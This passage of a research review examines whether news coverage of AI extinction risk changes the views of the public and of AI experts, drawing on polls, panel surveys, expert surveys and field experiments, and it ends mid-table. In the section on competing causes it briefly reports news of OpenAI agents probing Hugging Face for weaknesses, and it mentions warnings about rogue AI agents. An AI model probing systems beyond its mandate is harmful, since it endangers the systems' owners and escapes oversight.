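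None of the researchers who tested news about AI appear to have followed up with their participants later. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI chatbots or people tried to change someone's mind in a written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

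If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded at the same rate as the chatbots' effect, a rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale would shrink to about 0.04. The effect of a few headlines might fade even faster than that of a conversation, although people who keep seeing such stories may have less chance to forget them.

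## What polls and panel surveys show about repeated exposure

The experiments on AI news measure the effects of one frightening story within minutes. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of headlines, so they study repeated exposure through polls, in which they question a new sample each time, and panel surveys, in which they question the same people again.

Americans were more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021. General concern jumped in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. Two large studies, using data from before ChatGPT, found weak links between people's news habits and their views of AI.

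### What years of alarming stories should do

Habituation and party cues, like cultivation and agenda setting, are accounts of what happens if alarming stories repeat for years.

Habituation means people react less to something the more often they encounter it. Party cues are signals from politicians and commentators about what people on their side think. If the two sides' leaders disagree about AI, their followers' views should diverge even if everyone reads the same warnings.

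| Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Fear grows, most of all among heavy users of alarming media | Heavy and light users are equally afraid after years |
| Agenda setting | More people rank AI among the main issues | AI stays low in the rankings while coverage grows |
| Habituation | Each burst of stories has less effect than the last | A late burst moves opinion as much as an early one |
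| Party cues | Groups diverge once their leaders disagree | Both sides move together |

More than one account could hold at once. Liberals might follow cues from their side while conservatives get used to the warnings.

### News habits and attitudes in 2020

Bingaman and colleagues' framing experiment of March 2020 was part of a longer project. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, went back to 1,205 of the same 1,936 Americans that autumn. Both times they asked how far people supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). In March they had also asked how often people followed news about technology. In a simplified form, their model was:

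support in autumn = 0.48 × support in March + 0.10 × technology news use + other factors

The scale for news use had four steps, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Among people who started with the same level of support, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than those who rarely did.

News coverage between March and October 2020 was mostly favourable, with 55% of stories presenting AI as progress and 33% as a danger, including some that did both. The result fits what Brewer and colleagues call the loudness hypothesis, that people move towards whichever message they meet more often. By the same logic, years of mostly alarming coverage should lower support, but this panel couldn't test that.

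Some other results suggest that people do not simply absorb the news. When Brewer and colleagues asked what first came to mind about AI, 13% of people described a danger and 9% described progress, the reverse of the balance in the news. Another 11% mentioned science fiction. In a model that included interactions between different kinds of exposure, following the news made no difference (−0.01) for people who seldom watched science fiction or talked about technology. Its apparent effect was concentrated among people who did either.

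Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a survey that covered far more people but only at one point in time. Pew interviewed 32,330 adults in 20 economies by telephone from December 2019 to March 2020. Of those who gave a clear answer, 65% called AI a good thing for society, ranging from 43% in France to about 85% in India.

People who came across science news more often were slightly more favourable. Each step on a scale from "never" to "often" multiplied the odds of a favourable answer by 1.09, which would raise a 65% chance to about 67%. Trust in institutions and a belief that science benefits society were much more strongly linked to favourable answers, with odds ratios of 1.66 and 1.72. When Rice and Wu looked at each economy separately, the link with science news was statistically significant only in Australia,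 South Korea and Sweden.

Both studies asked about technology or science news in general, so a person who reads phone reviews every day would have given the same answer as one who reads about AI disasters every day.

### Why people who follow the news differ

A link between news use and attitudes can arise without the news changing anyone's mind. Enthusiasts may choose technology news because they already like technology (a selection effect), and someone who becomes frightened of AI may start reading about it as a result (reverse causation). Brewer and colleagues reduced both problems by comparing people who had started with similar views. But someone who reads technology news every day might have warmed to AI that summer for another reason, such as using it at work.

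In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89% of Americans under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more pessimistic, with 47% expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of the oldest group. This simple correlation could badly mislead readers if they took it to show that hearing about AI makes people pessimistic.

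Grouping people by how much they use AI shows the opposite pattern. Among heavy users, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount and 29% expected a negative effect, compared with 53% and 54% among people who had not used AI in the past month. Isolating the effect of news therefore requires accounting for both age and AI use, and probably for many other factors.

Even the link between using AI and attitudes toward it depends on the question asked. In a YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users seem to be more hopeful about AI in general and more worried about the worst case. They may have learned something from the tools, or people who find AI powerful may be more likely both to use it and to fear it.

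### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg survey was also a panel. Its researchers questioned the same 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, so a change in the sample cannot explain a change in the result.

The share of people who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Following each individual's answers showed almost the same rise, 12.5 percentage points.

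People did not report hearing more about AI in that time, with 78% saying they had heard at least a moderate amount in the first round and 76% in the second. They turned against data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI as a whole. The cause was probably something about data centres, because a general mood of alarm should have affected both answers.

The total stayed stable, but many people evidently became more hopeful or more gloomy, and their changes cancelled out. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The AI questions covered how much people had heard, but not where they had heard it or in what tone, so the panel can't show whether people who came across alarming stories moved in a different direction from the rest.

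### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys are snapshots. One of the better series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
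|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in about eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT became popular and the first headlines about extinction appeared. Over the next three years of AI news, the total changed by no more than two points. If fear accumulated slowly with exposure, the total should have kept rising.

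A plateau like this could come from habituation, from a limit on how many people are inclined to worry, or from worry rising in some groups and falling in others. The last of these did happen. According to a Pew analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but by June 2025 the two parties were level, at 50% and 51%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults has continued to climb.

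The timing of the jump doesn't show that coverage caused it, either, because millions of people tried ChatGPT for themselves in the same months. Pew's question is also about daily life, so a person who likes AI at work and fears it will one day kill everyone could reasonably give any of the three answers.

### Liberals, conservatives and the end of humanity

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how worried they are, if at all, that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

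Chance can't plausibly explain the 19-point rise among liberals. Even if only 300 liberals had answered each time, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points. But YouGov surveyed different people in 2023 and 2026, so some of the gap could be due to people changing how they describe their politics.

Concern among Americans overall may have faded after the headlines of 2023 and then recovered. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey, apparently using the same question, in which 36% were concerned, a smaller share than in either political group the year before. By the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) found 45%, of whom 18% were very concerned. The recovery had begun well before the extinction debate of September 2026.

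Simple cultivation doesn't explain the split between liberals and conservatives well, because alarming coverage seen by both groups should have raised fear in both. It could still explain the split if liberals had seen much more alarming coverage than conservatives, but the little evidence available points the other way. Quotations in Allaham and colleagues' study suggest that right-wing outlets were more likely to discuss AI escaping human control, at least up to late 2024. Habituation could explain the split only if it worked on conservatives and not on liberals.

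Party cues explain the split more easily. Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treats AI development as an economic priority. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A conservative who hears frightening news but also reassurance from the president might end up about as worried as before, while a liberal has no such reason to discount the news.

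Liberals and conservatives may also trust different messengers. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI policy and first argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The difference isn't strictly a party cue, since none of the three is a Democratic politician. But industry warnings were a large part of AI news, and if only one side believes them, repeating them will widen the gap between the two sides' beliefs. Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

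Other surveys show less division. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026) reported that AI regulation was the least polarised of eight issues. Respondents said whether Kamala Harris would have handled each issue better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That gap of 65 points is still large, though smaller than the 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

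Liberals may also have their own reasons to fear AI. In the same survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing work to it, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. In March, YouGov (2026) found that people who called themselves very liberal were more likely than those who called themselves very conservative to have tried AI (71% vs. 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). Regular use might reassure people, or people who are already relaxed about AI might use it more.

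Data on each person's news habits could help decide between these accounts. If party cues cause the split, it should be widest among people who follow politics closely, since they hear the cues most often. If the split comes from the news itself, liberals and conservatives who read the same outlets should have similar fears.

### How the wording changes the answer

Three widely quoted American polls put fear of AI at 61% (Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023), 53% (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) and 63% (Politico, September 2026). The polls used different questions, so comparing their results doesn't show how opinion changed.

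Politico's figure comes from a survey of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The figure combines the 17% who thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total would be 37%.

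An earlier poll that asked how likely the outcome was got a much lower number, with 27% of 3,008 registered voters thinking AI likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). By contrast, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

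| Poll | What the question was about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likelihood that AI causes human extinction | 27% likely |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

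People can be very concerned about something they know is unlikely, as a nervous passenger can be about a plane crash. To "threaten" human survival also means less than to end it, and the word "potentially" makes agreeing even easier.

YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among YouGov's respondents who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned. The "not sure" option could therefore account for about nine of the 28 points between the two polls, and the rest must come from the wording, the method or events between April and September. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned when the same kind of question was about "a technology" instead of AI, so naming AI made little difference.

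People give different answers again when they have to name a probability. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common estimate was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A newspaper could accurately report either figure, and readers would get a very different idea of public opinion depending on which it chose.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates Politico's result. Respondents judged the size of a risk, not how afraid they were, and the largest single group in the 63% called it moderate.

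### Fear without priority

Jain's poll is also relevant to agenda setting. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and included AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of all other voters. Expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

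Three years of stories about extinction had not put AI near the top of the public's agenda by early summer 2026. Perhaps people who call extinction "likely" do not mean it literally, or they think politicians can do nothing about it. They may also think extinction is far off, while prices and healthcare affect them now.

Among fears about AI itself, extinction ranked below more immediate harms. In YouGov's spring survey, 63% of people were very concerned about deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio), 54% about the erosion of privacy, 45% about the replacement of jobs and 18% about the end of the human race. This fits the content analyses, which found that most reporting on AI's dangers was about immediate harms. We would also expect this pattern if people most fear what seems nearest, with or without the news.

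### September 2026 as a natural test

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people to something and not others. The extinction debate of September 2026 came close to being one because it began on a known date and spread very fast.

On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and accused AI companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Evan Hubinger had replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

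Axios counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's announcement that week. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the figure had reached 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as for an earlier prominent resignation from OpenAI. Fewer Americans than that saw it, because one person can view a post several times and many viewers live outside the United States. Still, probably few warnings about AI have reached so many people in a week.

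Several polls followed, including one that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its British survey to that week's warnings.

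To measure the episode's effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question, using the same method, shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Most of the difference between Jain's 27% in June and Politico's 63% in September could come from the questions, since one poll asked about likelihood and the other about levels of risk. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with YouGov's 45% from April has the same problem.

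The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from a Quinnipiac question about daily life, not extinction. In March and again in September, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The episode evidently didn't make people more pessimistic about every aspect of AI. It may have raised only their fear of extinction, which would fit the experiments, where the largest effects were usually on questions closest to what people had just read. It may also have had little effect on either that fear or their expectations for daily life.

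YouGov's extinction question is the best candidate for a comparison over time because its wording stays the same. But we can't tell from the two end points of the series, in 2023 and September 2026, whether liberals' concern rose gradually or jumped at the end. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to be concerned before Coxon resigned. When YouGov asked in March about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

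A small effect would be hard to detect. YouGov's spring survey had 1,099 respondents and a margin of error of 3.8 points. The margin for a change between two such surveys is about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2), so a rise of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

Many people evidently think AI leaders are honest when they warn about the technology's dangers, but don't trust them to deal with those dangers. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In a Quinnipiac poll two weeks later, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

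### Coverage and its rivals

Even a perfectly timed pair of polls would not isolate the effect of news coverage, because other events in the same weeks could also have changed people's views. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development. The Express Tribune reported Politico's poll on the same day that it ran a story about OpenAI agents that had probed Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its results.

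Most people learn of such incidents only through the news, so the effect of the event can't be fully separated from the effect of the coverage. The same is true of improvements in AI models. Axios described large advances over the previous year in how well AI could work independently, attack computer systems and speed up AI research. Polls don't distinguish fear that rises with the danger from fear that rises with the number of stories.

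People experience jobs, power bills and their own use of AI directly, so the effects of these are easier to separate from the effects of coverage. But personal experience can't explain most of the worry about jobs. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, while 74% said neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to it. Only 2% said they had lost any of these themselves. People who expected job losses but knew nobody affected must have formed their view from news, conversation or their own reasoning about what AI can do.

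Between the two rounds of the Annenberg panel, opposition to new data centres rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. People can see data centres being built locally and may expect to pay for them in their electricity bills. Liberals and conservatives moved apart on extinction, a danger that almost everyone has to rely on others to assess. The contrast suggests that party cues and trust in messengers matter most when people can't check a danger for themselves, though two questions aren't enough to establish a rule.

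Regular polling could separate some of these causes. YouGov already surveys Americans every week for *The Economist*. If it asked its extinction question every month, and also asked where people get their news, it would have a recent baseline when the next prominent researcher resigned with a warning. It could then compare people who had seen the warning with people who had not, and check a few months later whether any difference had lasted.

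## Whether coverage moves AI experts

There is almost no direct evidence on whether news coverage changes what AI experts believe about risk. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers different news stories, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the public, or published a study comparing the same researchers' views before and after a burst of coverage.

The closest research is by Luye Bao, a communication researcher. Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), considered AI scientists' media use along with their values and professional background. Bao and two colleagues later surveyed 2,352 AI scientists to test whether news consumption was associated with particular views of AI's risks and benefits, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Such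 a correlation would not show that the news caused the views.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, before the first great wave of coverage, and from 2,778 in October 2023, after it. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many researchers signed two well-publicised letters. One called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the other was the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk.

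Both surveys asked people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Randomly chosen groups also answered a more direct question about extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power.

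| Probability of | 2022: people | Median | Mean | 2023: people | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar because humans cannot control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

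None of the medians changed. The clearest change was a fall, from 48% to 38%, in the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The means on the direct questions hardly changed, but so few people answered those questions in 2022 that the margin of error on each change is about four points or more, so a small effect of coverage could go undetected. Many researchers could also change their minds without moving the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

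Researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023 they moved that date to 2047, after it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Researchers who had watched AI improve quickly would probably have answered this way regardless of what they had read in the news about extinction.

The share of AI experts who wanted society to give safety research more priority had also risen before the wave of coverage began, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. In 2023 it was 70%.

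### A few words can double the estimate

In both years, researchers gave a median 10% chance of extinction from humans failing to control AI, but only 5% from AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered each question, so the inconsistency is between the two groups' medians rather than within any one person's answers.

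Question wording also doubled the estimated time until machines outperform people. Some researchers were asked how many years it would take for machines to have a given chance of doing so, while others were asked for the chance within a given number of years. Answers to the first question put a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers to the second put it within 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys.

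AI Impacts kept these questions the same in 2022 and 2023, so wording doesn't explain the changes between those years. But the effect of wording does suggest that many researchers aren't firmly committed to their estimates. If a few words in a questionnaire can change an expert's answer, reading a frightening article the day before might too, though the surveys didn't test this.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate coverage

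ChatGPT, the letters and the news stories all reached AI researchers within a few months, and no group of researchers went unexposed. If the estimates had risen, Grace and colleagues could not have said which of these was responsible. The estimates barely moved, which could mean that coverage had no effect, or that it frightened some researchers while the technology's obvious mistakes reassured others.

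The two surveys also had different samples. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, and in 2023 to all those it could reach who had published at five conferences or in a journal. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the other respondents. Completion rates also differed, at 95% in 2023 and 73% in 2022, and the effect of that difference was harder to check.

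The surveys did not ask about news habits. They did ask how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. In 2023 the median estimate of extinction or similar was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Reading and thinking about the danger may raise the estimate, or people who are already worried may read and think more. (Two other tables in the same article are hard to reconcile. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the other, the median for those who had thought more is only 5%.)

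Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the method, that the median answer stays at 5% even among researchers who had at most discussed the subject a few times. The invitation also described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. Nirit Weiss-Blatt would add that the money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk.

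A panel survey would remove the problem of changing samples. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is one such survey, but its purpose is to collect forecasts, not to measure the effect of news.

### What researchers worry about most

AI Impacts has since published a survey from 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle summarizes the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

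O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
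| Keeping AI under control and in line with human values | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure as evidence that existential risk is too prominent in the media and in policy. They also criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast existential risk at all. But the two surveys can both be right, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Members of the public answered similarly in Jain's poll, which covered both extinction and their leading political issues.

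More researchers named hype or public misunderstanding than existential risk. One complained that people overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". For some experts, then, alarming coverage may be something to push back against. Expectations about the technology also mattered. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or control and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. (O'Donovan and colleagues left it to respondents to decide what the term meant, but it usually refers to AI that can do nearly everything a human can.)

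Both surveys may be unrepresentative of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 of the 99,516 people they invited, or about 4%. AI Impacts uses the 4% figure when it compares that survey with its own, which had a 15% response rate. Researchers in industry and those with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to answer the AI Impacts survey.

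### Experts and the public

AI researchers are much more hopeful than the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the British public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

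The two groups agreed far more about harms. Both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three possible negative effects. The public put worse customer service fourth, while researchers put less contact between people. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in at least 92 countries and answered a year later, though those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

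A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, also found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

If coverage made everyone gloomier, experts must be unusually resistant to it or must have started out much more hopeful. Both are plausible. People who like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and researchers can compare a news story with what they see at work. They also have a stake in the technology's success. Experts and the public could agree about harms because they read the same news, but they could equally agree because the harms are real or because both groups chose from the same ready-made list.

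### What experts thought stories distorted in 2020

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The interviews took place in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Some of the scholars worked in computing and others in fields such as literature, education and ethics. They said popular stories about AI were split between threat and salvation. In the hopeful stories, AI solved problems that politics could not, or seemed to work by magic, while in the frightening ones it surpassed and overthrew humanity, or threatened people's jobs and safety.

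The scholars all considered this split unhelpful. They blamed it on the media, science fiction writers and technology companies, which they thought exaggerated to win attention. Many felt that stories of superintelligence distracted people from what AI could do at the time. They wanted more stories about everyday uses, such as cooking or care for the elderly, and about who gains and loses from the technology.

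Chubb and colleagues recorded what these scholars believed about popular stories but did not examine the stories themselves. Their questions also assumed that some stories were dominant. The complaint that talk of superintelligence was out of touch with the technology is now dated, because AI in 2026 can do much more than it could in 2020.

The scholars were mainly describing how stories misled other people. People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. AI researchers may share this tendency. In 2023, 55% of those AI Impacts asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% in 2022. Experts' confidence that they are immune to coverage is not good evidence that they are.

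### How a field can misread its own opinion

Coverage could also change what experts think their colleagues believe. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) found that experts in one group misjudged each other's opinions by a wide margin. They surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the chance that such systems would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of the other experts in their group. Accurate guesses could earn them more money.

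| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts guessed 18 points too low, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The forecasters guessed about 15 points too high, but there were only seven of them. The philosophers and scientists were almost exactly right, so not every group misjudged its peers.

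Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may keep people from saying that digital minds could arrive soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Psychologists call this error pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers are worried about a danger but only 10 of them say so, while 40 of the 50 who are not worried speak freely. A colleague who listens to all 50 speakers will conclude that a fifth of the field is worried, when half of it is. If a public letter then encourages 20 more worried researchers to speak, the apparent share rises to 43% (30 of 70), although nobody has changed their mind.

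This could explain why warnings from AI researchers multiplied in 2023 while their anonymous estimates stayed flat. The news can also mislead in the other direction, because if reporters keep quoting the same few frightened scientists, other researchers may think fear is more common than it is. O'Donovan and colleagues believe a few powerful voices dominate the debate.

Caviola and Saad's result is too weak to settle the matter. It is based on 18 people and a question about machine consciousness, not extinction. People who expected digital minds soon may also have been more likely to take part. If so, the AI experts may have judged their field correctly and only failed to account for who had answered the survey.

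### Who moved first

Since experts supply many of the warnings, coverage may follow their opinions instead of shaping them. For example, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that a run of headlines in early January 2024 announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for an extremely bad outcome had been 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a reader could easily have mistaken a long-held opinion for a new one.

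News coverage of a survey can also influence answers to later ones. AI Impacts reports that its 2016 study was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. A researcher who answered in 2024 might have remembered the 5% figure from a headline and repeated it. That can't explain the 2016 figure, since there were no such headlines when researchers answered that survey.

In the autumn of 2026, too, the experts Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave their warnings before reporters wrote about them. Paul Christiano had become more worried by September, before newspapers reported his lecture in November. The coverage was a result of these warnings, so it cannot have caused them.

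Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development when the extinction debate was already in the news, so it is hard to tell whether their views or the coverage came first. Public attention may have made it easier, or more necessary, for them to say what they already thought. Their statements are therefore poor evidence that coverage changed their beliefs.

The order of events in September also does not show where Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano got their views. All three worked on AI and could draw on evidence that most reporters never see, but they had also spent years among people who discussed the danger. Oliver Habryka claims that LessWrong, a specialist forum, heavily influenced the leaders of most of the biggest AI developers, though he runs the forum and has reason to think it important. If he is right, specialist communities may have done more than newspapers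 to shape what experts fear, and those ideas then reached the newspapers through the experts' warnings.

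## Experiments that change people's sources

A survey experiment can show how a single story affects people within minutes. Researchers use field experiments, which are randomised trials in people's ordinary lives, to learn how a source affects the people who use it. They ask some people to follow a new source for weeks or months, give others something irrelevant or nothing, and then test everyone on the same questions. As in survey experiments, random assignment rules out a selection effect.

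Nobody appears to have run a trial that changes where people get their news about AI. Existing trials of changed sources mostly concern politics or health, and those that involve AI use it only to deliver the information. For example, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a *Washington Post* trial in which 10,922 readers saw AI-written answers above their search results and 26,639 saw ordinary results.

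The results carry over to AI only if people learn from AI news as they do from political news, and if AI coverage is about as accurate as the sources in the trials. A larger assumption is that knowing recent facts helps people judge a danger that experts dispute.

With those cautions, the trials suggest that adding reliable news makes people slightly better informed and leaving Facebook makes them slightly worse informed. Podcasts can also teach people, but in the one trial that sent the same fact-checks as text and as audio, short texts did at least as well.

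### Two weeks of ordinary news

*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) recruited 4,030 Instagram or WhatsApp users in France and Germany in March 2024. None of them already followed the news accounts in the trial. Two weeks later, 3,395 (84%) completed a second survey, and dropout was similar in the two groups.

One group followed two news accounts. In France these were France Info and Hugo Décrypte, the country's most popular news influencer, and in Germany they were the newspapers *FAZ* and *SZ*. The other group followed two accounts about subjects such as art, film or food. Altay and colleagues asked everyone to turn on notifications and send screenshots as proof.

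The first survey had three questions on current affairs, such as the date of the next European election. The second repeated these and added four about events of the previous two weeks, which nobody could have answered at the start. People also rated news stories from 1 (completely false) to 8 (completely true). Some were true stories from mainstream outlets, and fact-checkers had found the others to be false. Belief accuracy is the difference between a person's ratings of the true and false stories.

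| What Altay and colleagues measured | Effect of following news | In standard deviations | Effect among people who fully complied |
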